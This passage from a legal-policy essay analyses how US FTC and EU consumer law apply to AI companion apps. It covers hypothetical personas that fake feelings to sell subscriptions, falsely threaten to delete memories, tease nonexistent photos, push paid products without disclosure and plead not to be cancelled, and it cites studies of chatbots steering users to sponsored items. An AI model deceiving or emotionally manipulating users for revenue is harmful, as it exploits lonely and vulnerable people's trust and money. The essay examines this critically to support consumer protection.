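Unlike the others, Match did not invent anyone. Its emails told free users "You caught his eye" and invited them to subscribe, and the FTC alleged that millions of the contacts behind such notices came from accounts the company had already flagged as probable scammers. Match itself counted 499,691 subscriptions bought within 24 hours of an advert for a fraudulent message, over about two years. Some of those people would have subscribed anyway, so the figure does not measure the adverts' effect. In 2022 the court dismissed the claims about the false admirers, according to the docket on PacerMonitor, because federal law gives websites immunity for other people's content. The 2025 FTC settlement therefore covers a misleading guarantee, billing disputes and obstacles to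 cancelling.

In all five cases, a message suggested that somebody was interested in the user, who had to pay to reply or find out more. The cases are useful to anyone bringing a claim against a companion operator, because the FTC treated automated messages as the company's own representations and the hope of affection as a reason people pay. But in each case the false claim was that a human being was interested. JDI's users thought a woman in their town had written to them, whereas Mia's user has known for three weeks that she is a character in an app. The cases therefore apply directly to a persona that claims to be a person, but only by analogy to one that admits to being software and says it is lonely.

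### The argument from simulated feeling

Some campaigners think the analogy holds. The consumer group behind Public Citizen's *Counterfeit Companionship* (2026) calls the design of AI companions inherently deceptive. Put in terms of the FTC's test, the argument would run like this:

1. The persona tells the user that it misses or needs them.
2. A reasonable user takes this as a statement of fact.
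3. The statement is false.
4. The statement is likely to affect whether the user pays.

Transcripts can establish what the persona said. When told that the user was about to unsubscribe, Nomi's character replied that it "would miss you deeply". Such words can be deceptive even if they don't appear beside a price, because the FTC considers the whole course of dealing.

An agency would not have to settle whether a language model could have feelings, a question on which philosophers disagree. If the operator has no reasonable basis for telling a customer that its companion Theo will miss her, the claim is deceptive whether or not the model has feelings. Many of these lines are also false because they describe activity between conversations, such as "I've been thinking about you all day." In an ordinary chatbot, the model does nothing until the next message arrives.

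The effect on payment is plausible but hardly proven, since the farewell experiments by De Freitas and colleagues did not involve money. The FTC presumes that express claims matter to buyers' decisions, however, unless the operator produces evidence that they don't. An operator that had trained its persona to tell users, just before renewal, that it missed them would have trouble arguing that the words had no effect.

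The remaining premise, about what a reasonable user believes, is a serious problem for the argument. The user downloaded a product sold as AI, perhaps picked the persona's name and hair colour, and may have rewritten its personality twice, so they do not seem to be under any illusion.

The best answer is that a user can consistently believe both that Theo is software and that he cares about her, because knowing that he is a program doesn't settle whether he feels anything. Some users surely do believe both, and the FTC needs to show only that a significant minority of reasonable users do. But it would need evidence of this, and behaviour is poor evidence of belief. Someone who says a polite goodbye to a chatbot may be acting out of habit, and people cry at films without believing that anyone has died.

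An investigator could survey paying users about what they understood by "I miss you" and whether they thought it was true, since the FTC accepts surveys, consumer testimony and expert opinion as evidence of what a claim conveys. Without such evidence, the argument that the phrase is deceptive would probably fail for ordinary adults. It would be stronger for young children, and stronger still if the operator's own marketing promised that the companion really cares, because the FTC presumes that the meaning a seller intended is a reasonable one to take. It would also be stronger if a user sincerely asked "Do you actually feel this?" and the persona answered yes.

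Even a perfect survey of users' beliefs would miss some customers who need protection. A user may be certain that her AI companion feels nothing, yet pay because she finds its plea for money unbearable. She has no false belief, so nobody has deceived her. Any legal protection for her would come from rules about unfairness or undue pressure.

An operator's most natural reply is that the persona is fiction. An actor playing Romeo does not lie to the audience when he declares his love, and a user who sets up a romance with a vampire has agreed to hear a fictional character speak. This reply works well for conversation but less well for a request for money, because the payment is real and the user makes it outside the story. Fiction can excuse Mia's nervousness but not "I took a picture for you", because that line also tells the customer what he will find behind the paywall.

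The operator could also call the words puffery, meaning exaggerated sales talk that ordinary consumers do not take seriously. The FTC generally leaves such talk alone, and the UCPD likewise allows exaggerated statements that nobody is meant to take literally. "You'll never find a better girlfriend" would qualify. "I cried when you left" does not fit well, because it reports a particular event instead of overstating a quality. Calling the words puffery does not settle much, though. The FTC once rejected a puffery defence from a company that sold a television antenna as an "electronic miracle", because buyers who had read its other claims would give the phrase some credence. The survey was supposed to find out whether users take the persona's words seriously.

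Opinions raise a similar problem. The FTC usually tolerates them, but only if the speaker honestly holds them. When a persona says "I think you'd be happier with Premium", it is unclear whose opinion that is. If it is the operator's, the operator needs an honest view about this customer's happiness, and it probably has none.

Disclosure is the operator's best defence. A clear notice that the companion is an AI tells users what JDI's tiny symbol failed to make clear, and it defeats any claim that the user thought a human was writing. It does not address whether the AI has feelings, so a careful operator would have to address that too. A disclaimer may also fail if the seller's other conduct leads people to disregard it. The policy statement cites a car dealer whose salesmen talked buyers into ignoring a warning in the sales contract. A persona that laughs off the notice ("they make me say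 that") would have much the same effect.

Even a good disclosure might not change what users do. In an experiment by Salvi and colleagues, "Sponsored" labels made little difference to which books people chose. An operator could therefore correct the deception and keep most of the revenue.

### False statements about the product

These difficulties don't arise when a persona makes a false statement about the service. "I will be deleted if you leave" and "I'll be smarter if you upgrade" are claims about what happens to data and which model the customer gets, so an engineer can check them. The second is false if subscribers get the same model under a different label. Knowing that the persona is software makes such claims more believable to users, because software can be deleted or upgraded.

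The FTC is more likely to act on false claims about a product than on a persona's claims about its feelings. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) counts three cases since April 2025 in which the agency alleged deceptive marketing claims related to AI, and quotes the agency's promise to pursue companies that deceive consumers about what their AI products can do. A case about a false upgrade claim would therefore be routine. *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (Mondaq) reports that the federal government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a review of FTC theories of liability that "unduly burden AI innovation". The FTC would invite that objection if it brought a case that depended on whether users believe in a persona's loneliness, because such a case would be new.

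The false version of the plea to renew is a very clear case of deception. Theo's claim that he will forget the widow without Premium is express, false, and about a central feature of what she pays for. The FTC treats information as material even if it affects conduct other than an initial purchase, so her decision about renewing counts. The claim is also deceptive under Article 6 because it is false about a main characteristic of the product. An accurate page about data retention in the app's help section would be unlikely to protect the operator, because Theo contradicts it in the conversation she actually reads.

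In the true version the operator does delete the memories, so Theo's warning is accurate. It could still mislead by omission if, say, the operator lets departing users download their memories, or restores them for anyone who returns within a month, and Theo lets her believe that the loss is immediate and final. Otherwise Theo doesn't deceive her about the product, and the only claim left to question is that he would mind. An operator whose persona has been making a false threat can therefore comply with deception law either by dropping the threat or by starting to delete the memories, though the second would leave the widow worse off.

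The locked photo is a harder case. Mia says she has taken a picture, and the blurred image suggests the same, but no picture exists yet. That is a false statement about the existence of something the operator is selling, which is the first item on the Article 6 list. The operator would answer that this makes no difference, because the user knows that every picture of Mia is computer-generated, will get one if he pays, and is unlikely to care whether the software made it before or after his payment. That answer is fairly good in both systems if the picture he gets resembles the blurred one. It is a bad answer if the blur is a stock image and the new picture shows something else, or if he gets no picture at all. In either case he would not get what he paid for, just as NGL's customers paid for a name and received the make of a phone.

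Mia's remark that she was nervous about sending it adds little to a deception claim, though it may be why he taps. After he declines, she writes that maybe one day he'll want to see her, but this message contains no factual claim about the product.

### Complaints about Replika and other companions

In January 2025 three advocacy groups asked the FTC to investigate Luka, the company that operates Replika. Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People's Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* (2025) describes their allegations that Replika's advertising targeted vulnerable people with false promises and that its design deceives users into becoming attached. Encode, one of the three groups, said that Replika offered itself as a girlfriend and therapist who would cure loneliness and treat mental illness, but was built to exploit users for "time, money, and personal data".

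The two allegations have very different prospects. A promise to treat an illness is a health claim, and the FTC presumes that health claims are material and expects evidence for them. The allegation about attachment depends on the argument from simulated feeling and on what users believe. *AI App Replika Accused of Deceptive Marketing* (Chow, 2025) reported the filing in *Time*. The complaint does not seem to have led to any public action against Luka, but the only source that says so explicitly is the anonymous AI Companion Blog, which is weak evidence. The FTC doesn't have to answer such complaints, and its investigations are usually confidential, so we can't infer much from its silence.

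In June 2025, a coalition of consumer and digital rights groups filed a second complaint, Consumer Federation of America's *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025). It concerns therapist characters on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio that claimed to have professional credentials and to keep conversations confidential, according to 404 Media's *AI Therapy Bots Are Conducting 'Illegal Behavior,' Digital Rights Organizations Say*. These claims are a much stronger basis for a deception case than declarations of love, because whether a licence exists is a matter of fact and the 1983 policy statement specifically covers speakers who misrepresent their qualifications. The operators can again point to the fictional setting, but someone looking for help with depression probably isn't looking for fiction.

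The FTC opened a general inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025, ordering seven companies, including Character Technologies but not Luka, to provide information. In the resolution behind the inquiry, the FTC describes products that simulate "interpersonal relationships" and says that vulnerable groups such as children and the elderly most need its protection. The FTC does not accuse anyone by opening an inquiry of this kind, but the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit advised its clients in *FTC Launches Inquiry Into AI Chatbots Acting as Companions* that enforcement might follow.

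On 8 January 2026, Kentucky's attorney general sued Character Technologies under state law. Law Street Media's *A New Wave of Litigation Over AI Chatbots* calls the case the first by any state against an AI chatbot company. The state alleges that the company put profit ahead of safety. That charge is broader than deceiving users into paying, and a ruling on it might not settle whether a persona's "I miss you" can be a false claim to a customer.

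## Hidden commercial purpose: advertising inside an intimate conversation

A persona can mislead a customer without telling her anything false. When Ada recommends herbal drops to a woman who can't sleep, the drops may be as good as Ada claims, but the woman doesn't know that their maker pays the operator for each sale. An investigator proves a false statement by comparing the persona's words with the facts about the product. Proving a hidden commercial purpose depends instead on whether the user could tell that the words were meant to sell something, and their accuracy is no defence.

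### The rules on disguised advertising

Advertisers disguised adverts as newspaper articles long before chatbots existed, and regulators wrote much of the law on hidden advertising with those adverts in mind. Five rules are relevant to advertising in conversations with AI companions.

| Rule | What it forbids | Effect on consumers that an enforcer must show |
|---|---|---|
| UCPD, Article 7(2) | Failing to identify the commercial intent of a practice "if not already apparent from the context" | The average consumer is likely to make a transactional decision they would not otherwise have made |
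| UCPD, Annex I, item 11 | Using editorial content in the media to promote a product, when a trader has paid for the promotion and neither the content nor clearly identifiable images or sounds reveal this | None |
| UCPD, Annex I, item 22 | Falsely claiming or creating the impression that the trader is not acting for business purposes, or falsely posing as a consumer | None |
| FTC policy statement on deceptively formatted advertisements (2015) | An advert that misleads reasonable consumers about its nature or source | The mistake is likely to affect what they do about the product or the advert |
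| FTC endorsement guides (revised 2023) | An endorsement that omits a connection between endorser and seller, if the connection might affect the endorsement's credibility and the audience does not expect it | The same as for any other deception |

Annex I lists the practices that the EU bans in all circumstances, so an enforcer only has to show that the conduct matches one of them. Article 7(2) requires more evidence but covers more situations. It also applies when a trader gives important information unclearly or too late, so disclosing commissions only in the terms of service would probably not protect Ada's operator.

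The two American documents explain how the FTC applies Section 5. They are not statutes, and the agency would still have to prove deception in court. Under the 2015 statement, an advert's format can make it deceptive even if every claim about the product is true. A seller can also break the law by disguising its first approach to a customer, even if it reveals the truth before the customer pays.

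The endorsement guides require a disclosure that is difficult to miss and, online, unavoidable. Since 2023 they have also covered endorsers who only appear to be individuals, which includes computer-generated influencers and presumably personas too. Gorecki (2023) told a law firm's clients in *When Chatbots Go Rogue* that FTC staff had already warned companies that year to identify native advertising (adverts made to look like the content around them) in chatbot replies.

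### The paid recommendation

Article 7(2) fits Ada's message closely. The woman was talking about her nights, Ada's reply reads as concern from a friend, and nothing in the context suggests a commission. The operator could argue that she would have bought the drops anyway, and the evidence on this point is limited. When Salvi and colleagues told people which books were sponsored, roughly one in seven of those who had kept a persuasively promoted book changed their minds. One person in seven is not the average consumer, but under the UCPD's recitals courts decide this question by judgement, not statistics. A court would probably accept that people reconsider a friend's advice when they learn that someone paid for it. The American test is easier to meet, because one in seven could well be a significant minority.

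The enforcer would not need this argument if item 11 applied. The commission should count as payment, since the EU's Court of Justice held in 2021, in a case about the clothing retailer Peek & Cloppenburg, that any benefit with a monetary value counts if it is clearly linked to the promotion. It is less certain that a private chat is "editorial content in the media". Under the European Commission's 2021 guidance, the phrase is broad enough to include some influencers' posts, but Ada, unlike an influencer, writes to only one person.

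Item 22 is a weaker basis. The woman knows that a company runs the app, and Ada has never denied it. If Ada had added "nobody pays me to tell you this", item 22 would probably apply.

In the United States, the endorsement guides cover this case well. Ada appears to be an individual with an honest opinion about another company's product, and few users would expect her to be on commission. To comply, the operator could state in the same message that the maker of the drops pays it for each sale. The operator would still need evidence that the drops help people sleep, because that is a separate claim.

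### Adverts in chatbots at the end of 2026

General assistants now carry a lot of advertising. OpenAI launched adverts in ChatGPT in early 2026, and by the end of August they were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reported in October that the number of advertisers had then risen from 20,000 to more than 100,000 in about two months.

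OpenAI chooses adverts based on the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and responses to earlier adverts. Someone who asks about recipes may see an advert for meal kits. The advert has a label and appears separately from the answer, rather than in the chatbot's own words. OpenAI promises that advertisers cannot influence answers or read conversations.

An operator would need little engineering to make a chatbot sell products. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) discusses an earlier test of 23 leading models, most of which recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price when the operator gently nudged them to. The follow-up study found that users can largely defeat such steering with a short prompt, and the best of the four it tested cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open-source models. This helps someone booking a flight, but few people would ask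 for a comparison table when a friend worries about their sleep.

Most adverts known to appear in companion products are recognisable as adverts. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Character.AI users complained in February 2026 about adverts in the middle of their chats, and that some said the adverts wiped out the message they were typing. These adverts were intrusive but clearly distinct from the character's own messages.

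Chai may have gone a little further. SmartyAds, an advertising technology company, promotes its partnership with the advertising network Kontext by inviting readers to see a contextual advert inside a live conversation on Chai. Kontext's software analyses each session and generates an advert to suit it. A Kontext sales page lists virtual characters among the kinds of app the company serves, and offers a text advert that appears as part of the model's reply. That format is technically close to Ada's recommendation. But Kontext's newer documentation lists only image, video, full-screen and banner adverts, so the company may have dropped the text format.

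Nobody seems to have documented a companion persona that recommends other companies' products for pay. But operators have a reason to try it, since fewer than 5% of companion users subscribe, according to research by the ad quality firm Deepsee.io that Rijo cites.

### My Friend Cayla

My Friend Cayla, a talking doll that answered children's questions through an internet-connected phone app, mixed promotion into friendly conversation. In December 2016 the Norwegian Consumer Council reported in *#Toyfail*, its investigation of connected toys, that the doll came with scripted phrases praising Disney films and that the app's provider had a commercial relationship with Disney. In a complaint to the FTC, US consumer groups said Cayla told children that her favourite film was *The Little Mermaid* and that she loved going to Disneyland.

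A child would have had great difficulty recognising these Disney lines as promotion, and their parents might never have heard them. But no authority is known to have ruled on the lines, perhaps because the doll's security problem was so much easier to prove. Germany's telecommunications regulator banned the doll in February 2017 as a concealed listening device, since a stranger nearby could connect to it by Bluetooth. France's data protection authority also objected to its poor security.

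Cayla's makers wrote its advertising phrases in advance, so investigators could find them. A language model could word a recommendation differently for each user and make it only when someone mentions, for example, sleeping badly. An investigator who didn't mention sleep would not see the recommendation.

### Whether friendship and selling can share a conversation

The existing rules allow Ada to sell the drops if the operator labels the message. Figueroa (2026), in *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*, argues for a stricter rule that would keep commercial and relational conversation apart. The argument can be set out in six steps:

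1. People come to a companion for care, reassurance or intimacy, and they don't experience the conversation as a market transaction.
2. Whether persuasion is acceptable depends on who is speaking and what the listener expects, as well as on the content.
3. An advert in the persona's voice uses a warm tone and expressions of concern, which people ordinarily take as signs that nobody is selling to them.
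4. Such an advert therefore misleads people about what kind of conversation they are having, even if its claims are accurate.
5. Each user loses only a little at a time, so few will notice or sue, but the losses add up across millions of users.
6. The law should therefore keep advertising out of these conversations.

The second step draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, under which information should move only in ways that suit the setting where people shared it. A patient expects a doctor to pass test results to a specialist but not to a life insurer. Figueroa adds that companion operators have little need to infer what their users want, because users have already written it down.

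Figueroa's legal examples don't fully support the last step of the argument. ROSCA allows a seller to step in just after a customer has bought something from another company, if the seller discloses the terms and the customer expressly agrees. Article 7(2) likewise requires traders to identify their commercial intent but doesn't forbid it. In its 1997 case over Joe Camel, the cartoon character in a cigarette campaign, the FTC charged that the campaign was unfair because it encouraged children to smoke, not because it failed to identify an advert. The FTC later dropped the case.

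These laws support a ban on undisclosed advertising in companion chats, and Figueroa asks for no more than that in the abstract. Later in the article, Figueroa proposes that lawmakers ban all advertising in dialogue, including anything attributed to the persona. The parts of the argument about misleading people can't justify this broader ban if a label would stop them from being misled.

An operator would also dispute the first step, since users know that a business runs the app. Many run into a message limit or a blurred selfie within minutes of downloading it. But knowing that a company wants to make money is different from knowing that someone paid for a particular sentence. Item 11 protects newspaper readers even though they know that newspapers sell advertising.

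People may also expect chatbot adverts in general without accepting them. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports a small survey of 48 people, in which 56% expected adverts in chatbot replies within a year but only 4% found them acceptable.

### Whether labels work

A label helps only if people notice it and take it into account. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) tested a chatbot that worked products into its replies, with a blue "Sponsored" link in the corner of each reply that contained an advert. Participants struggled to detect the adverts. They tried to change their advertising settings by asking the chatbot instead of clicking on the link. A companion user would probably ask the persona too, so the persona's answer may matter more than the label.

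Two further results from the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues suggest that its labels made so little difference because people were not taking them in. Without labels, only 22% of those whom the chatbot had tried to persuade noticed any steering, but those who noticed it identified the promoted books correctly about 80% of the time, so the main difficulty was noticing the steering at all. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, people who had seen the labels gave up their books about as often as people who had not. If people had fully taken in the labels, they should already have known which books were sponsored.

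Disclosing a chatbot's instructions can make it much less persuasive. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a government policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale among those who saw no disclosure, and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent label identifying the content as AI-generated. It rose by only 6.3 points among those who saw the label along with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim.

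Unsurprisingly, the AI label did nothing, since nearly everyone in all three groups knew they were talking to an AI. This is still a problem for the EU's AI Act, which since August 2026 has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are talking to an AI. The third group's result is also relevant to the objection that users know the product is a business. Every participant had heard that the conversation came from a campaign promoting the policy, so they already knew who wanted to persuade them. Seeing what the campaign had told the chatbot to do still halved the effect.

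The two experiments' results are not fully consistent, because Salvi and colleagues also warned people that the chatbot would promote certain books, and the warning made little difference. Their warning was much less specific, though, and people may have little reason to resist a free book that sounds good, whereas they may care about being talked into a political opinion. Buying sleep drops from a trusted companion differs from both situations.

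For Ada, a disclosure like the one that worked might read: "The maker pays us for each sale, and we told Ada to mention the drops when you talk about sleep." Few operators would volunteer this. Participants who saw the chatbot's instructions rated it as colder and more manipulative, and they supported stronger penalties for the campaign. If such a disclosure keeps working over months of use, a complete ban on adverts in companion chats seems excessive, at least for adults. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that people may get used to it, and companion users would see it far more often than participants in a single session. Figueroa's broader ban would be much easier to defend if the effect wore off.

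### When the persona sells the operator's own subscription

When a persona asks a user for money, there is usually no outside advertiser. Mia and Theo promote their own operator's subscription, so it is much harder to identify what is hidden from the user. The endorsement guides probably don't help, because they cover connections that the audience does not expect, and everyone expects a persona to be connected to the company that runs it.

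The plea to renew names Premium, which the widow has paid for and has just decided not to renew. The commercial intent is apparent from the context, so Article 7(2) probably does not apply. She may not know that the operator instructed Theo to write when a customer turns off renewal, and may think he noticed and was upset. The experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggests that learning of such an instruction could change her response. A lawyer could argue that the instruction is material information under Article 7, but this would stretch a rule that has usually required traders to disclose that they are selling, not how they decided what to say.

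The locked photo is a better case because of its timing. Mia writes that she took a picture without mentioning money, and the subscription offer appears only after the user taps. The Court of Justice held in *Trento Sviluppo* (2013) that entering a shop can be a transactional decision, and tapping on a blurred picture is arguably similar. If so, the operator identified its commercial intent too late. The FTC's rule about a disguised first approach leads to the same argument in the United States. But the argument works only for the first picture or two. A user who has met the paywall several times knows what a blurred picture means, and he loses little more than a few seconds by tapping.

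The costly quarrel may hide the most of any dialogue in which the operator sells its own service to an adult, because Leo never mentions money. If the operator tuned him to start arguments when the free messages are running low, the quarrel is a sales technique that the student cannot recognise, and Article 7(2) would fit it well. If nobody did, there may be no commercial intent to disclose. An enforcer would need the operator's instructions, training data or internal test results to find out.

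## Unfairness and consent to charges in US law

Some appeals for money are neither false nor disguised, such as the true version of Theo's plea to renew. Deception law does little for the widow who receives it. But Section 5 also forbids unfair practices, and a practice can be unfair even if the customer fully understands it. To show unfairness, the FTC has to prove harm instead of a false belief, and weigh that harm against the practice's benefits.

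### The three-part test

Congress wrote the unfairness test into Section 5(n) of the FTC Act in 1994. A practice is unfair only if it "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers", as quoted in National Law Review's *FTC Commissioner Argues Balanced Approach to Unfairness Complaint Cases*. The injury must also be one that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. These conditions come from the FTC's unfairness policy statement, a letter it sent to two senators in December 1980.

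The injury is usually a loss of money. Risks to health or safety also count, but emotional harm ordinarily does not. A footnote allows an exception for extreme cases with tangible injury, and compares them to debt collectors' harassing late-night calls. The FTC would therefore have to base a case on what the widow paid, not on her distress at Theo's message.

A small loss counts as substantial injury if many people suffer it. In a 2003 speech, Howard Beales, who then ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, gave the example of the pest-control company Orkin. Orkin had promised customers lifetime termite protection for a fixed annual fee, then raised the fee on 207,000 contracts by about $7 a year. The increase brought in more than $7.5 million, and the FTC found it unfair in 1986.

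The FTC considers a practice unfair only if its harms outweigh its benefits. For example, a seller who leaves out complex technical data makes it harder to choose a product but may also charge less for it. The FTC also considers the burdens a remedy would impose, including paperwork and weaker incentives to innovate.

When judging whether consumers could have avoided an injury, the FTC starts by assuming that they can protect themselves by comparing products and refusing bad ones. It steps in when a seller "unreasonably creates or takes advantage of an obstacle" to free choice. The policy statement's examples include a seller who dismantles an appliance for "inspection" and refuses to reassemble it until the owner signs a contract, and one who sells fraudulent cures to seriously ill cancer patients. The FTC calls the second undue influence over highly susceptible buyers. It admits that undue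 influence is hard to define, and says it will use this ground only against "substantial coercive-like practices and significant consumer injury".

The FTC may treat established public policy as evidence that a practice is unfair, but not as the primary basis for that finding, according to Fair's (2019) outline of FTC law. An investigator who thinks it is wrong to use lonely people's attachments to sell to them must still prove an injury.

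### Purchases in children's apps and games

The best-known cases about in-app purchases began with children who ran up charges on their parents' accounts. The later ones also cover adult players.

| Company | Design at fault | Sum | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple (settled January 2014) | A parent's password for one purchase also allowed 15 minutes of further purchases | At least $32.5 million in refunds | Express, informed consent before any charge |
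| Google (settled September 2014) | No password at first, then one that opened a 30-minute window | At least $19 million in refunds | The same |
| Amazon (court ruling, April 2016) | No password at first, then one for only some purchases | More than $70 million made available for refunds | A refund process |
| Epic Games, maker of *Fortnite* (settled December 2022) | Confusing buttons that could trigger a purchase with one press | $245 million in refunds | Affirmative consent to charges, and no locking of accounts over disputed charges |
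| Cognosphere, maker of *Genshin Impact* (settled January 2025) | Several layers of virtual currency that hid the cost of prize draws | $20 million penalty | Parental consent for purchases by under-16s, with odds and exchange rates disclosed |

Parents using Apple's system entered a password, but according to the FTC, Apple didn't tell them that this would let a child keep buying for 15 minutes, and often didn't tell them that it would complete a purchase. One woman's daughter spent $2,600 in an app called *Tap Pet Hotel*. Google's system initially let children buy things just by tapping on pop-up boxes. Google added a password request in 2012, but the box gave no information about the charge. The FTC also alleged that Google's staff called the problem "friendly fraud".

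Amazon refused to settle, so its case is the only one of the five in which a judge decided whether the billing was unfair. The federal court in Seattle ruled for the FTC without a trial. It rejected the argument that parents could have avoided the charges, reasoning that customers could not be expected to look out for purchases inside apps labelled free. It also counted the time parents spent pursuing refunds as part of their injury.

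Epic's players could buy something by accident while trying to wake the game from sleep mode or preview an item. The FTC also objected that Epic locked the accounts of customers who disputed charges with their card companies, which cut them off from everything they had paid for. Epic paid another $275 million in a separate case about children's privacy.

The purchases in *Genshin Impact* were mostly deliberate. Players bought one currency, exchanged it for another and spent that on draws for rare characters. The FTC alleged that these exchanges hid how much players were spending and that the company misled them about their chances of winning. The penalty also covered violations of a children's privacy law.

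In the FTC's Apple case, *Statement of Chairwoman Edith Ramirez and Commissioner Julie Brill* (Ramirez and Brill, 2014) says that companies may not charge people for purchases they did not authorise, whether in a shop, on a website or on a phone. *Genshin Impact* adds that a buyer might not have properly agreed to a price that the seller has made very hard to work out.

The child's gift only partly fits these cases. If the girl's coins run out and the app charges her father's stored card for another pack without his approval, the facts are close to those in the Apple and Google cases. But he did approve the first pack, so if Pip persuades her to spend the coins left from it on a scarf, there is no new charge for him to authorise. Any objection then has to concern the price in coins or the persuasion itself.

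### Consent to a subscription

ROSCA sets similar conditions for automatic renewals. The seller must disclose all material terms before taking the customer's payment details, obtain express informed consent before charging, and provide a simple way to stop the charges. Mufarrige (2026), the current director of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, reports in *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium* that the FTC obtained $2.5 billion from Amazon under this law, including more than $1.5 billion for consumers. Mufarrige says the bureau is enforcing ROSCA "vigorously".

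The FTC accused Amazon of enrolling people in its Prime subscription without their consent and making it difficult to cancel. At checkout, shoppers saw a prominent button for joining Prime, while the option to buy without it was harder to find. Shortly before the settlement in September 2025, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken ROSCA by collecting billing details before it disclosed the terms. The settlement requires Amazon to provide a clear button for declining Prime, which can no longer say "No, I don't want Free Shipping," and to make cancelling as easy as signing up.

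The label behind that last requirement was a mild form of confirmshaming, but the FTC's point was that customers needed a clear option to say no. The subscription screen gives a user who declines Mia's picture such an option.

The widow turned off automatic renewal, apparently without difficulty, and Theo wrote to her the next morning. ROSCA would probably not stop him from asking her once to reconsider. ROSCA would be easier to apply if the app made her tell Theo she was leaving before it would process the cancellation, or if he pleaded with her at every step, because cancelling would then no longer be simple. The false version of his message is also a problem under ROSCA, because someone who renews to save memories that were never at risk has hardly given informed consent.

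### Purchases that the buyer knowingly makes

If the widow renews, she reads the price, knows what Premium includes and presses the button herself. She is an adult paying with her own card. None of the remedies in the app cases, such as a password, a clearer price or a second confirmation screen, would help her, because something Theo wrote persuaded her before she reached the payment page.

The precedents differ most from persona-driven solicitation in what the FTC would have to show. In the app cases, it could prove that consent was missing or defective by examining the screen. To apply unfairness law to the widow's case, it would have to argue that a seller can wrong a customer by how it gets her to want something.

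The best authority for that argument is *Arthur Murray Studio of Washington Inc v. Federal Trade Commission* (1972), in which the Fifth Circuit described adults who signed contracts for dance lessons under intense emotional pressure. A 69-year-old widow signed seven contracts in twelve months, for a total of $17,820 (well over $100,000 today). Salespeople worked in relays, sometimes while managers secretly listened in. They used customers' unhappy past experiences and promised social status and companionship. One customer testified that staff approached her about every two weeks for something small and every two months for something big, and added, "I was a nervous wreck there most of the time."

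The court accepted that the studios offered "companionship for the lonely and the socially insecure" and that many customers were satisfied. It still upheld an FTC order that barred the studios from signing anyone up for more than $1,500 at a time. A similar cap would also be a natural remedy for companion products, because it would limit sales made through a persona without anyone having to decide which of the persona's sentences are manipulative.

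The case is weaker support than its facts suggest. The studios also used trick advertisements and sham dancing tests, so the whole case involved deception, and the FTC had not charged unfairness to consumers as a separate offence. On appeal, the studios disputed only the $1,500 limit. The decision is also older than the three-part test, though the FTC cited it in the 1980 policy statement as comparable to overt coercion, noting that teams of salesmen had refused to let a customer leave the room. Theo's user is freer to leave than that customer was, because she can put down her phone.

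### The staff warnings of 2023 and 2024

FTC staff have twice warned that chatbots that exploit trust may violate Section 5. The first warning, *The Luring Test* (Atleson, 2023), was a post on the agency's business blog by an attorney in its advertising division. Atleson noted that people could easily come to think a chatbot "understands them and is on their side". He argued that manipulation could be unfair or deceptive when it led people to act against their intended goals.

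In *Succor Borne Every Minute*, Atleson (2024) told companies not to manipulate people through their attachment to an AI companion, for example by inducing them to pay for more services or steering them to affiliated businesses. He also wrote that a bot should not plead to stay switched on when someone tries to cancel.

These examples cover Mia, Theo and probably Ada, so the post matches the five dialogues more closely than anything else FTC staff have published. But it is weak legal authority, because it is advice from one attorney, and he cited no case for the point about attachment, only a proposed rule to make subscriptions easier to cancel.

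Neither warning is current guidance. Engadget's *The FTC has removed all business blog posts from the Biden administration* reported that the blog no longer had any posts from between 21 December 2020 and 7 March 2025, when both warnings were published. Copies remain available on a New York University website. An appeals court struck down the final cancellation rule on procedural grounds in July 2025, and in March 2026 the FTC asked for public comment on whether to try again.

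Deleting a blog post does not change Section 5, and the FTC could still bring the case that Atleson described. The agency has shown some interest in the subject, as its 2025 inquiry into companion chatbots includes questions about how companies make money from users' interactions, according to Frankfurt Kurnit. But an operator that reads only what the agency now publishes would not learn that FTC staff once objected to this conduct.

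### Whether regretted spending is an injury

An unfairness claim over the plea to renew must meet every part of the test, and injury is harder to establish than it seems. The injuries listed in the policy statement do include money spent on unwanted goods under coercion. The widow had turned off renewal the day before, which is better evidence that she did not want another year than any later testimony.

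The operator would reply that she changed her mind. She got a year of Theo, with his memory intact, at the price shown on the screen. By contrast, Orkin's customers received nothing for their extra $7, and the parents in the Apple case had not agreed to buy anything. People can regret buying a gym membership without anyone having wronged them. Beales warned against this kind of case when he said that the FTC's role was to promote consumers' choices, not to second-guess them.

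Regret alone probably isn't enough to show unfairness, but proof that the appeal itself produced purchases people did not otherwise want could be. An operator can easily test this by sending the appeal to a random half of the subscribers who turn off renewal, then counting how many in each half come back and how many of those soon cancel again or ask for a refund. Nobody outside the companies has such figures, but if the appeal kept 5,000 people paying $20 a month for three months longer than they wanted, they would have lost $300,000 in total.

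### Whether an attached user can avoid it

The hardest thing for anyone bringing the claim to show is that the user could not reasonably have avoided the injury. The widow can ignore Theo's message or turn off notifications. The farewell experiments by De Freitas and colleagues suggest that most people can refuse a needy chatbot, at least one they have only just met.

The FTC does not fault cancer patients for buying a fraudulent cure, even though they could have refused it. It recognises that a seller can exploit a condition that makes it hard to refuse. In this case, the operator also built the product that made the user susceptible. The appeals court that upheld the Orkin decision in 1988 reasoned that people can avoid a harm in advance if they have reason to expect it and some means of escape. A widow who downloads a free app for company has little reason to expect that, a year later,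 it will use her late husband's name in a sales message.

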